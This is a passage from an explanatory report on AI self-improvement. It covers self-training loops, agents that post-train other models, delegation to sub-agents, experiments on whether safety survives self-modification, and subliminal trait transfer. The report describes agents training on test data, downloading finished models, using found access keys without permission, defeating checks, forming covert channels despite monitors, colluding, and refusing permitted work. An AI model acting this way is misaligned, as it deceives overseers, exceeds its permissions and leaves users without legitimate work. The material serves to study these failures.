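1. The Solver answers each question ten times, and the system treats the most common answer as correct. If p is the share of answers that agree with it, the Challenger earns 1 − 2|p − ½|, minus a penalty for writing similar questions.
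2. The trained Challenger writes 8,000 questions. The system keeps those on which three to seven of the Solver's ten answers agree.
3. The Solver trains on these questions and earns a reward whenever it gives the majority answer.
4. The next round starts with the new Solver.

Before any penalty, the Challenger earns 1 point for a question on which five answers agree and 0.2 for one on which nine agree. It therefore learns to write questions at the edge of what the Solver can do.

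A model with 4 billion weights began with an average score of 42.6 on seven mathematics benchmarks. The table shows its progress in one experiment, along with that of a version in which a single model did both jobs. "Correct labels" is the share of majority answers that Google's Gemini judged correct.

| Round | Score, two models | Correct labels | Score, one model | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
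| 1 | 48.1 | 71% | 47.3 | 63% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56% | 47.0 | 47% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 49% | 45.6 | 33% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42% | 43.9 | 34% |

Most of the gain came in the first round. By the fourth round, the two-model system had lost more than a third of its gain, and the single model had lost most of its gain. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model answering its own questions is overconfident because the same biases shape both the questions and the answers.

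The labels got worse partly because the Challenger's questions became harder, as intended. The Solver's majority answer was therefore wrong more often, and the Solver then earned rewards for repeating the mistake. A separate check with GPT-4o as the judge also found a decline over three rounds, but from 79 to 63 percent, so the decline is more certain than the exact figures.

Bad labels don't fully explain the later decline. The smallest model tested, with 600 million weights, got worse after its first round even though about 71 percent of its labels were correct, while the model with 4 billion weights was still improving when about half of its labels were wrong. Huang and colleagues think that training a model only on material it wrote itself may also make its output less varied and amplify its biases.

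The same problem affects models that answer questions about images. According to *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026), label accuracy in the VisPlay system fell from 72 to 61 percent over three rounds. In the paper's alternative to voting, a model describes an image as a list of claims, such as the colour of a mug and its position beside a book, and a checker verifies them one at a time. An ordinary program then writes questions from the description and computes the answers. Those answers can still be wrong if the checker misses an error, but they don't automatically become less reliable as the questions get harder.

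*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps R-Zero's loop but gives the Challenger human-written examples and mixes human questions into the training. R-Zero can also prepare a model for ordinary training. Huang and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model scored 2.35 points higher when trained on human-labelled questions after R-Zero than when trained on those questions alone.

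*MM-Zero* (2026), which trains image-reading models without outside data, was still improving after five rounds, so decline within a few rounds isn't inevitable. R-Zero stopped improving sooner, but five rounds is still a short run for a process meant to work without supervision.

### Agents that train another model

To build a successor, an agent would have to manage a whole training project, from finding data to testing the result. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a small version of this. Each agent received a base model, which can continue a text but hasn't learned to act as an assistant. The agent had ten hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, to raise the model's score on a given benchmark. It had internet access but no starting code or data. The 28 tasks covered every combination of four base models and seven benchmarks.

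In one task, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach a model to write short Python functions. Claude collected about 203,000 training examples, but training on them took too long, and the failed run used most of the first six hours. Claude cut the number of examples to 20,000, trained again, tracked down a missing configuration file and then did one more run. The model's score rose from 0 to 37.3 percent, and the Claude usage cost $4.62.

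The table gives average scores across all tasks, with more weight on the harder benchmarks. The two highest agent scores come from *TrainExplorer* (2026), which used the same tasks and time limit in November.

| Who did the post-training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 7.5% |
| Nobody, but the prompt included worked examples | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in March 2026 | 23.2% |
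| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2% |
| A team of agents running GLM-5.2 | 39.0% |
| The companies that released the base models | 51.1% |

The companies' models are an imperfect human baseline. Their engineers may have used thousands of chip-hours, but they were trying to make generally useful assistants, while each agent had to improve only one score. An agent could therefore beat them easily on a narrow task. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, for example, raised one model to 89 percent on calling software functions correctly, compared with 67 percent for the version Google had released. The second row of the table provides another baseline, the score a model could achieve with a few worked examples and no training. In March, most agents scored below it.

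Some agents broke the rules by training on the test questions, downloading a finished assistant instead of training their own, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. Rank and colleagues used a language model to detect contaminated data and model swaps, and they gave the runs it caught only the base model's score. An agent that controlled its own evaluator could have kept the higher score.

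None of these agents built its own successor. The models they trained had between 1.7 and 4 billion weights and were much less capable than the agents themselves. A successor would need a far larger base model and far more computing power, and someone would have to check it for habits picked up from its predecessor as well as measure its score. The experiments do show that the engineering skill needed for such a project improved quickly during 2026.

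### Choosing which experiments to run

An agent can be good at engineering and still spend its budget on the wrong experiments, so *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated engineering from the choice and interpretation of experiments. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the code. The benchmark has eight unpublished AI research tasks, such as choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt could use one H100 for up to 40 hours within a 120-hour limit.

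Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and gave each task to at least two of them. The experts worked with the same coding agent and the same budget, and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline. A model's score is its compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = expert's computing hours / model's computing hours

The multiplier is the time the expert needed to reach a result divided by the time the model needed to reach the same result. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2.

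Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.30, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including pay. The best models have quickly become more economical at reaching expert-level results, with their multiplier doubling about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results has improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration.

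Experts still accounted for chance better than Claude Fable 5.1 did. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, which would be a serious weakness in a system meant to improve AI.

Models also benefited from having a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to establish the size of the effect, but the result is relevant because much real research also lacks a ready-made score.

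They also examined 540 of the models' submissions and found no component that was new to the research literature. The human submissions had none either. About 72 percent of them combined existing methods, 20 percent tuned a known recipe and 8 percent modified a known component. So the tasks and the budget may explain the lack of new ideas as much as the models do.

TasteVal gives the model its research problem, so it doesn't test whether a model can pick a good one. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested a related skill in *TASTE* by asking models to judge 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for human researchers and 50 percent for guessing. The researchers' preferences served as the right answers, and nobody carried out the projects to see which were better.

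### Splitting work among copies and sub-agents

Suppose the coding agent has to replace an outdated library in four parts of a program. It could update them one at a time, or it could act as a lead agent and assign each part to a sub-agent, with a prompt that gives the relevant files, the goal and any limits. The sub-agents work at the same time and report back. The lead agent then combines their edits, resolves conflicts and tests the whole program.

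Splitting a task among agents usually saves time but uses more tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. If a program has four parts that each need 30,000 tokens of work, and any agent working on it must first read 20,000 tokens of background, a single agent uses 140,000 tokens. Four workers use 200,000, because each reads the background, and the lead agent might use another 30,000 to split and merge the work. The team then uses 64 percent more tokens but finishes in about 43 percent less time, if speed depends only on the number of tokens that agents must process in sequence.

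Copies can instead all attempt the same task. If each has a 30 percent chance of success and their results are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 83 percent. But the correct answer then has to be identified, which a coding agent can try to do by running tests. If there is no test, and the copies that fail all make the same mistake, a majority vote among the five is right only 16 percent of the time. Copies have the same weights, so they may well make the same mistakes, as the labels in R-Zero show.

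A fair comparison gives a single agent the same resources as the team. Jaffe and Sherburn came close to this by having Claude Opus 4.8 do the TasteVal tasks alone, both planning the experiments and writing the code.

| | Researcher and coding agent | One agent |
|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 95 percent interval | 0.45 to 1.78 | 0.38 to 1.80 |
| Average model cost per run | $190 | $101 |

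The single agent and the split system got statistically indistinguishable results, but the split system cost almost twice as much. Part of the extra money paid for monitors that the single agent didn't have. The single agent did about three times as many training runs but scored its work only half as often, and was slightly more likely to act on random changes in the score. The comparison also isn't exact, because the separate coding agent ran at a lower reasoning setting. The experiment tested two agents with different roles taking turns, so it doesn't show how well a team of parallel workers would do.

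In *TrainExplorer*, a team of agents scored 39.0 percent on the post-training tasks, while a single agent with the same underlying model and chip time scored 31.7 percent. One agent proposes a change, another carries it out and a third works out what it did. A planning agent also draws on a library of more than 300 research papers, and each experiment changes only one part of the training process.

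Those last two features seem to explain much of the advantage. In tests on the smallest base model, the team scored 37.8 with both, 32.5 without the planning stage and 34.2 without the rule about changing one thing at a time. A single agent could also use a library and follow that rule. In addition, the tasks limited only chip time and hours, so the team was free to use more tokens.

OpenAI offers a mode of GPT-5.6 Sol that uses sub-agents. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) gives the company's scores on a test of command-line work as 91.9 with sub-agents and 88.8 without. That would mean about a quarter fewer failures. Measuring how much of this comes from having several agents would require giving the single agent as many tokens as the sub-agent mode uses.

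Extra tokens may help even when there is only one agent. In another TasteVal experiment, Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, though the interval for that factor, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, which would mean no improvement. Its total cost rose by 53 percent.

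Splitting work among copies helps least when each step depends on the one before. A researcher who needs one result to choose the next experiment can't save much time by running both at once. Jaffe and Sherburn note that more machines allow more experiments in each round, and that a longer run allows more rounds of learning. If half of a job has to be done in order, even unlimited copies can at best halve the time it takes.

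### Whether limits survive delegation

A lead agent can also omit instructions when it writes its workers' prompts. Suppose people tell the coding agent not to touch the payment code, and the agent tells a worker only to make the checkout tests pass. The worker may edit the payment code without learning of the rule. If each prompt independently had a 95 percent chance of including the rule, an agent with 20 workers would have only a 36 percent chance of passing it on to all of them. According to the formal results on sub-agents, an agent may also obey a limit and still have no reason to pass it on.

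TasteVal shows two ways to enforce limits between agents. The model that planned the experiments wasn't allowed to run them, so its command line blocked Python and similar programs. The coding agent needed the hidden test data to score submissions, so Jaffe and Sherburn couldn't lock the data away. They told the agent never to reveal the data and had a language model check every report before the planning model saw it. Another monitor checked every proposed experiment before it reached the coding agent.

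An auditing agent then searched each run for broken rules, and people confirmed what it found. The final submissions of the four newest models had no violations. Some other submissions did, most often training on validation data, which every task forbade. When Opus 4.8 worked alone, without the monitor that checks experiments, one of its 48 scored submissions broke a rule.

These results are good news about delegation under close supervision. But every run with two agents had monitors, so the results don't show whether the limits would have held without them. Monitoring was also easier than it would be in a large team, since there was only one channel between the two agents. In the leak experiment that Gong and colleagues describe, agents developed covert channels despite monitoring.

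A worker may also break a rule that the lead agent passed on correctly. In PostTrainBench, agents that had received the rules directly still trained on test questions. To tell whether a rule was lost in delegation or the worker broke it anyway, researchers could give some workers the original rule word for word and others the lead agent's version, then compare how often each group breaks it. For limits that the scaffold can enforce, such as which folders a process may change, applying the same permissions to every worker is safer than relying on the prompt.

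### What each route requires and what remains afterwards

| Route | Computing power | Access | What needs checking | After the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the weights on self-written data | Under a minute per small edit in SEAL, much more for large models | The weights and a way to train them | The new ability and everything the model could do before | The gain lasts, but later edits can erode it |
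| Retrain on self-written questions | Repeated answers to thousands of questions, plus training | The weights and a way to train them | Whether the answers are right | The gain lasts, but further rounds can reverse it |
| Train another model | Ten chip-hours for a small test, vastly more for a successor | A base model, data and chips | The new model's behaviour, and whether the training followed the rules | The new model keeps the gain, and its maker is unchanged |
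| Run copies | Grows with the number of copies | Machines or an account that can run the model | Each result, or the best one | The extra capacity ends when the copies stop |
| Start sub-agents | The workers' own use, plus splitting and merging | A tool for starting agents, with suitable permissions | Each result and how the results fit together | The extra capacity ends when the sub-agents stop |

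These routes differ more in the access they require than in their cost. An agent that uses a rented model over the internet can start more copies with an ordinary account, but it can't retrain the model unless the company that owns it provides a way. The SEAL and R-Zero experiments used models whose weights anyone can download.

Running more copies isn't by itself partial self-modification, and Niu and colleagues classify multi-agent reasoning as test-time scaling. Ten copies of the coding agent can repair roughly ten times as many bugs in a day, but each copy is as likely as the original to fail on a given bug.

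Running copies or sub-agents becomes self-improvement when their results change a lasting component. R-Zero, for example, samples ten answers from one Solver and trains the Solver on the majority answer. A coding agent could also save the best of ten repairs as a reusable skill, or rewrite its scaffold to start four workers whenever a job is large enough. Niu and colleagues would not count merely storing the results for a later training run as improvement during use, because the running agent stays the same and only the retrained version benefits.

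## Experiments on whether safety survives repeated self-modification

When an agent makes a lasting change to itself, any faults in the change persist along with the benefits. Researchers have begun to follow agents through series of such changes and count how often the agents break rules.

### A shortcut that passed every test

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly edit small programs that handle permissions, such as whether a user may read a file or has agreed to a purchase, in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*. Each program was correct at the start. In the main experiments, the models had to make the program more efficient without weakening any permission rule. A separate log recorded what the program did, so the program couldn't pass by hiding a forbidden action or by refusing every request.

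In one version, a full permission check used 12 units, looking up a permission's version number used 1, and the protected action used 1. The starting program ran the full check every time, so each request used 13 units. An edited program could save the result and repeat the full check only when the version number changed. If the permission never changed, a hundred requests would then use 212 units instead of 1,300.

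The shortcut is safe as long as every change in permission also changes the version number, which was true in all the initial tests. The researchers then introduced delegated permission, where one person's access depends on another's. If the person who delegated access loses it, everyone whose access depends on theirs loses it too, but their version numbers stay the same. The edited program then keeps using an answer that is now wrong, while the starting program avoids the error because it checks permission every time.

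Zhang and colleagues ran 72 series of edits, which they call histories, and changed the rules after four rounds. Half the histories used delegation and half used a similar rule about classified resources. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited, 22 were unsafe after the change. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to refuse work they should have done, and Qwen3 Coder's stayed correct. In other runs GPT found much larger savings than Qwen, so its programs may have relied on more assumptions about when permissions change.

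### Why unsafe programs kept running

Systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine keep an archive of programs with their scores. Zhang and colleagues used parts of that system and of OpenEvolve, an open-source system, in 48 more histories and changed the rules after eight edits. In 22 of these histories, the system was still choosing an unsafe program after 100 edits, although the archive contained a correct one every time.

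The system ranked programs by their scores from when they were first tested. In one history, GPT wrote a program with the shortcut on the third edit. That program scored 0.108 but would have scored 0 under the new tests. The archive also held correct programs from the ninth and thirteenth edits, but the unsafe program ranked above them because of its old score. When the researchers rescored the archive, the system switched to the program from the thirteenth edit before the editor had written any new code.

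The table shows how many of the 48 chosen programs were unsafe. The independent tests used combinations of events that had not been used in editing or selection. A fully correct program must be safe and also do all the work it is permitted to do.

| How the system chose | Unsafe, main tests | Unsafe, independent tests | Fully correct, independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old scores, 60 edits | 22 | 25 | 6 |
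| Refreshed scores, 60 edits | 0 | 3 | 43 |
| Old scores, 100 edits | 22 | 24 | 9 |
| Current tests, 100 edits | 0 | 6 | 42 |

Rescoring removed every failure that the main tests could detect, but a few programs had faults those tests didn't cover. One Sonnet program saved a separate decision for each request but only one version number for all of them. After permission changed, checking request A updated the number, which made the old decision about request B look current.

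The researchers also compared two checks in the first 72 histories. Rechecking only the program that the editor would work on left all 22 unsafe programs in use. Rechecking only the program that would run removed all 22 on the main tests, even though the editor sometimes still started from unsafe code. The system ran about 23 percent more tests and still saved 36.4 percent of the original running cost.

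A failed program can also stay in use when the rules haven't changed. In each round, the system tests the current program and two proposed replacements. If all three fail, a rule that only rejects failed proposals leaves the current program running. In tests starting from 42 programs that had already failed, all three failed 6 times with GPT as editor and 8 times with Sonnet. In each of these cases, the system remained unsafe if it kept the current program and became safe if it restored the original.

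In a follow-up with 198 histories, unsafe programs ran in 346 rounds after full testing began. The tests had caught the failure each time, but the same code ran again. All but one of these rounds involved Qwen, which often couldn't write a working repair. A better editor would therefore make this rarer, but the acceptance rule still has to specify what runs when nothing passes.

Restoring the original program works only if it still passes. In 24 further histories, the researchers changed the rules so that every stored program, including the original, was wrong. The safe choice was to pause until a repair passed, which took one round in 23 histories and two rounds in the other.

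### Repairing programs and keeping the savings

The success of repairs also depended on which version of the program the editor started from. Three cheaper editors (Devstral 2, GLM 4.7 Flash and Qwen3 Coder) spent six rounds repairing the same 42 failed programs. At the end, 14 programs were still unsafe when the editors had worked from the failed version, compared with one when they had gone back and edited the original. Most of the difference came from Qwen. GPT and Sonnet left at most one program unsafe either way.

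Starting each edit from the original, sound code didn't prevent new mistakes, but it seems to stop them from carrying over into the next edit. In the tasks about user consent, 63 of 72 histories became unsafe at some point when the editor always started from the original, compared with 61 when it built on the latest version. But only 7 were still unsafe at the end, compared with 48.

The main study ran 288 histories with each method for 12 rounds. Except where noted in the table, the system used only half the tests in the first three rounds.

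| Method | Unsafe at the end | Fully correct | Running cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the latest version | 65 | 193 | 60.9% |
| Edit the original | 10 | 269 | 47.9% |
| Block forbidden actions as the program runs | 0 | 253 | 47.9% |
| Use all the tests from the start | 0 | 288 | 43.4% |
| Roll back to a stored program that passes current tests | 0 | 288 | 43.5% |

The last two methods kept most of the savings with no failures. The 60.9 percent saving in the first row is inflated because some of those programs lowered their cost only by skipping necessary checks. In one consent task, a repaired program did the full check on all four requests instead of one. The repair raised its cost from 16 to 50 units and reduced its forbidden actions from two to zero.

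The savings exclude the cost of testing, which exceeded them if each version handled only one batch of work. If each version handled 100 batches, the total cost including testing was 35 percent lower with rollback and 37 percent lower with full tests from the start.

The researchers chose rule changes that would break a plausible shortcut, so these failure rates don't predict how often ordinary systems will fail. They also tried self-improvement on customer-service agents for airlines and shops, and there was no sign that it made the agents worse at respecting withdrawn consent. After a customer withdrew consent and the conversation moved on for four exchanges, the agents proposed a forbidden change to the records in 42 of 224 cases before self-improvement and 40 of 224 after six rounds of it. With twelve exchanges, the number fell from 21 to 17.

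### Memory, tools, workflows and weights

Many self-improving systems keep changes that help with the task without checking how those changes affect safety. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that unintentionally leads to harmful behaviour. They studied four components separately, and the table gives their results for two of them, memory and workflow, on a test of harmful coding requests.

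| Component and measure | Before | After | After a simple fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: harmful requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful requests carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

**Memory.** An agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds solving ordinary software problems and recording strategies that had worked. Adding those notes to its prompt was alone enough to make it refuse far fewer harmful requests. The fix was to instruct the agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide independently.

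Agents can also learn the wrong lesson from their memories about what people want. Shao and colleagues gave seven models records of past actions and the ratings they had received, in areas such as customer service and medicine. In more than 60 percent of cases, leading models copied the actions that had earned high ratings at the expense of the people they were serving, for example by offering refunds nobody had asked for. They never did this without the memories. The researchers wrote the records themselves, so the result shows that models are vulnerable to misleading memories, but not how often such memories arise. However, in a simulated run of 100 customer conversations, an agent formed a misleading memory on its own. Its behaviour was stable until it got a high rating for granting an unreasonable refund request, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed.

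A system called AFlow spent 20 rounds improving how an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B organised its coding work. The best workflow made three attempts and then combined them or picked one. This final step favoured detailed answers, and a more detailed answer to a harmful request is usually more harmful. Adding a safety reminder at that step helped only a little.

In the experiment on tools, each agent first did a harmless task for which it might write a tool, such as one for unpacking archives. It then got a similar task where a carelessly written tool could cause damage. Across eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5 percent of cases on average, and the worst, GPT-4o, did so in 76 percent. These figures include both faulty tools and sound tools used carelessly, so they don't isolate the effect of saving and reusing tools.

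Agents were even worse at judging other people's tools. When the researchers hid malicious code in popular software projects, the best model rejected only 7.3 percent of them. Telling it to assess each project's safety first raised this to 69 percent. Much of the failure therefore came from not checking for malicious code, which is easier to fix than being unable to recognize it.

**Weights.** Models that trained themselves on tasks they had generated became less safe on every benchmark in the study. The decline was gradual, unlike the sudden collapse in the memory experiment. One computer-use agent refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before it trained itself, but not afterwards. Extra safety training raised another model's safety score from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its score before self-training.

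These results don't show that self-generated data is especially dangerous, because even harmless fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) can weaken safety, as Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*. Separating the effect of self-generated data from the effect of fine-tuning itself would require training the same model for just as long on harmless data that people had chosen.

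A safety test in the loop helps only if it covers the hazard. Yang and Xu (2026), in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, let an agent rewrite the instructions it used to control a simulated robot arm. A rewrite had to pass at least three more practice episodes and be no less safe. The resulting versions completed 18 to 42 more of 99 unfamiliar episodes than the original. However, the arm hit the table seven times in those episodes, always under improved instructions. The part that hit it hangs 12 millimetres below the fingertip position that the robot's tools report, so the agent could not learn of the danger. Yang and Xu concluded that the software controlling the arm's movement should enforce the clearance from the table, regardless of the instructions.

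### Whether unsafe changes get passed on

A drop in safety after one update doesn't show that the problem will grow over many updates. Gong and colleagues also warn that finding the same fault in several descendants doesn't prove they inherited it, because they may all have been exposed to the same cause. Researchers therefore need to trace where the fault came from.

Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno (2026) in which such a trace was possible. The researchers used Hyperagents, the system whose improver can edit itself, and planted tasks in its benchmark that could be completed only by skipping a security check on websites' certificates. The improver added a permanent instruction to skip the check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after more rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark, probably because nothing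 in the clean tasks favored removing it. A self-improving system therefore can't be relied on to fix a problem once the original source is gone.

### Drift over several rounds

An agent's habits can also shift as it learns what gets rewarded. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave agents mathematics problems that they could solve by reasoning alone or with a coding tool. Agents lost 0.2 points for reasoning alone and 0.7 for using the tool. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one, so the tool is worth using on hard problems if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points.

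The agents first solved up to five easy problems and then moved on to hard ones, with a record of their earlier choices and rewards in the prompt. The table shows how they did on the hard problems. The last two rows show versions of Qwen3-4B that the researchers had trained to use the tool, using two training methods, DPO and GRPO.

| Model | Tool use, no easy problems first | Tool use, after five | Accuracy, no easy problems first | Accuracy, after five |
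|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

A few easy problems were enough to cancel the benefit of the extra training. The weights never changed, though, so clearing the record would restore the original behaviour. The danger is that a self-improving agent might save such a record in its memory. Tool use is also not itself a safety property, and a firmly trained refusal might not fade as easily.

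Han and colleagues also had groups of eight agents play a game in which colluding paid off only if enough of them did it. When four colluders were enough, training against collusion cut the collusion rate from 76.8 percent to 57.1 percent with DPO and 35.7 percent with GRPO, but collusion increased again as the agents saw it succeed. When six or eight colluders were needed, early attempts failed and collusion often fell almost to zero. In a separate bargaining game, agents trained with DPO stuck to their assigned roles fairly well for all six rounds. Behaviour therefore doesn't always get worse over time, because it follows the feedback, which can also reinforce good behaviour.

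To catch drift early, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, proposed a Goal Drift Index. It compares an answer with the model's first answer to the same task:

drift = 0.38 × change in meaning + 0.29 × change in the spread of answers + 0.21 × change in layout + 0.12 × change in vocabulary

Each change ranges from 0 to 1, and the system stops if the total exceeds 0.44. Over up to 20 rounds, Qwen3-8B improved its scores by 18.3 percent on coding, 16.8 percent on mathematics and 3.8 percent on truthfulness. Average drift was between 0.32 and 0.36 in all three areas. The model broke no coding or mathematics rules but broke the truthfulness rules 170 times, most often by making things up.

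A basic weakness of the index is that it measures change rather than harm. Suppose a model corrects a wrong answer and sets it out differently, with changes of 0.2 in meaning, 0.3 in spread, 0.6 in layout and 0.5 in vocabulary. Its drift is 0.35, about average for the experiment, although the answer improved. By contrast, changing "unsafe" to "safe" in a long answer might hardly raise the index.

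The experiment also has little to do with self-modification, because the model revised only its answers. Sahoo and colleagues didn't run a version without the safeguards, so the experiment can't show whether the safeguards made a difference. They also give two very different figures, 27.5 and 91.5 percent, for the share of tasks on which the model's answers settled. Counting forbidden actions, as in the permission experiments, is a more direct measure when people can say in advance what is forbidden.

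### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Suppose the coding agent trains a successor on records of its own work, and people first remove every record that shows a bad habit. The successor might still pick up the habit. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, demonstrated this kind of transfer with a harmless trait:

1. They gave a "teacher" model a liking for owls.
2. The teacher wrote sequences of numbers.
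3. They threw out any output that contained anything except numbers in the right format.
4. They trained a "student" model on what was left.
5. They asked the student about its favourite animal.

The students named owls more than 60 percent of the time, against a baseline of about 12 percent, according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*. The researchers got similar results when they used code and simple mathematics instead of numbers. They also found that a teacher could pass on broadly harmful behaviour through data that looked innocent.

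Filtering rules out the simplest explanation, that some mention of owls had slipped through. Cloud and colleagues also found that the trait transferred only when the teacher and student shared the same base model. This rules out a second explanation, that the numbers contained a message about owls that any model could learn from, because a student with a different base model should then have learned the trait too.

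A more likely explanation is that a network uses many of the same weights for unrelated things. If the student starts with the same weights as the teacher, training it to produce the teacher's numbers may also bring its other preferences closer to the teacher's. According to Nature Asia's summary, the exact mechanism was still unclear when the study appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. The traits were also simple, such as favourite animals and trees. The published version adds an exception to the rule about shared starting points. According to *Subliminal Learning*, a summary by the DAIR.AI Academy, traits could pass between small handwritten-digit recognition networks even when they started with different weights.

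Later work suggests that the effect is fragile, at least in models whose weights are public. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, looked at the training method. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights W₀ alone and trains a small addition to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are small tables of numbers, α sets the size of the addition, and the rank r limits how complicated the addition can be. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks, which differed by animal. It was weak or absent at very low or very high ranks, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

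The effect also depended on the student's prompt. The table shows how often a Qwen student trained at rank 32 mentioned wolves after learning from a wolf-loving teacher. Before training, it mentioned them 8.9 percent of the time.

| Prompt during training | Tested as Qwen | Tested with no prompt | Tested as ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen..." | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT..." | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |
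| No prompt | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

A hidden trait is less likely to appear if the successor runs under a different prompt from the one used in training, but a test under a different prompt could also miss the trait completely. For example, the student in the second row would seem to have almost no interest in wolves when tested as Qwen, even though it would talk mostly about them as ChatGPT.

Nief and colleagues couldn't examine the GPT models in the original study because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning. They also found no effect in Llama 3.1. Subliminal learning is therefore most relevant when an agent uses LoRA to fine-tune a copy of its base model on its own output. This is also one of the least compute-intensive ways for an agent to make a successor. A company that trains all the weights of a new and larger model has less reason to worry about subliminal learning.

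### Longer runs and more capable agents

Most of these experiments were short. The longest permission histories had 100 edits, and other experiments stopped after three to twenty rounds. An agent that edits itself every night would pass 100 edits in just over three months.

A system that makes no errors in a short run may still fail in a longer one. In one set of permission experiments, GPT's programs were correct in all 792 rounds. Even if the rounds had been independent, this would only rule out a failure rate above about 0.4 percent per round, with 95 percent confidence. At that rate, an agent that edited itself nightly would have a 77 percent chance of failing at least once in a year. The evidence is weaker than this because many of the histories shared a starting program, so the rounds weren't independent.

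The experiments also kept much of the system fixed. In the permission study, the language model that wrote the edits never changed, people wrote the rules, and the tests were correct for what they covered. An agent that retrained its own weights would also change the model writing the edits. Zhang and colleagues found that stronger editors repaired failures faster, but GPT's programs most often became unsafe under the new permission rules, so it's hard to tell from these results whether more capable agents would be safer overall.

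The permission study also did not involve an agent that was trying to get round the tests. Some self-improving systems have done this without being told to. One variant of the Darwin Gödel Machine scored well by defeating a check instead of fixing the problem the check was meant to detect. Rescoring and rollback both rely on test results, so neither would remove a program that had learned to pass the tests while still behaving unsafely. A more capable agent might also recognise when it was being tested and behave well only then. To find out how well these safeguards work, researchers would need to try them on agents that can tell tests from real use and gain something by cheating.

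## What the development of AI inside companies shows

AI companies now use their models to write code, run experiments and design hardware for their next models. This is partial improvement on a far larger scale than in any of the experiments, and people still make some of the decisions. It's harder to measure because the companies are building products rather than testing a theory, and they hold most of the evidence.

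### Cheaper training for the next model

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. An engineer gives it a working program and an evaluator that scores new versions automatically. Google's Gemini models propose edits, and the system keeps the promising versions to build on, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine does with agents. But most of the programs AlphaEvolve improved were not part of AlphaEvolve itself.

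Some of AlphaEvolve's changes help to run or train Gemini. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing power. It also made a matrix multiplication routine 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. Another change removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google planned to use the simpler circuit in a future AI chip.

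The gap between 23 percent and 1 percent is typical of this kind of improvement. A routine that runs 23 percent faster takes about 19 percent less time, so if that shortened training by only 1 percent, the routine took up about a twentieth of the training run. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5 percent. Ten savings of 1 percent would shorten training by almost 10 percent, but they don't make Gemini any better at finding the next one unless Google uses the computing power it saves to train a better model.

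### How much of the work Claude does at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, covers more of the development process. By May 2026, the company's Claude models had written more than 80 percent of the code it merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have publicly put the share at 90 percent or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code.

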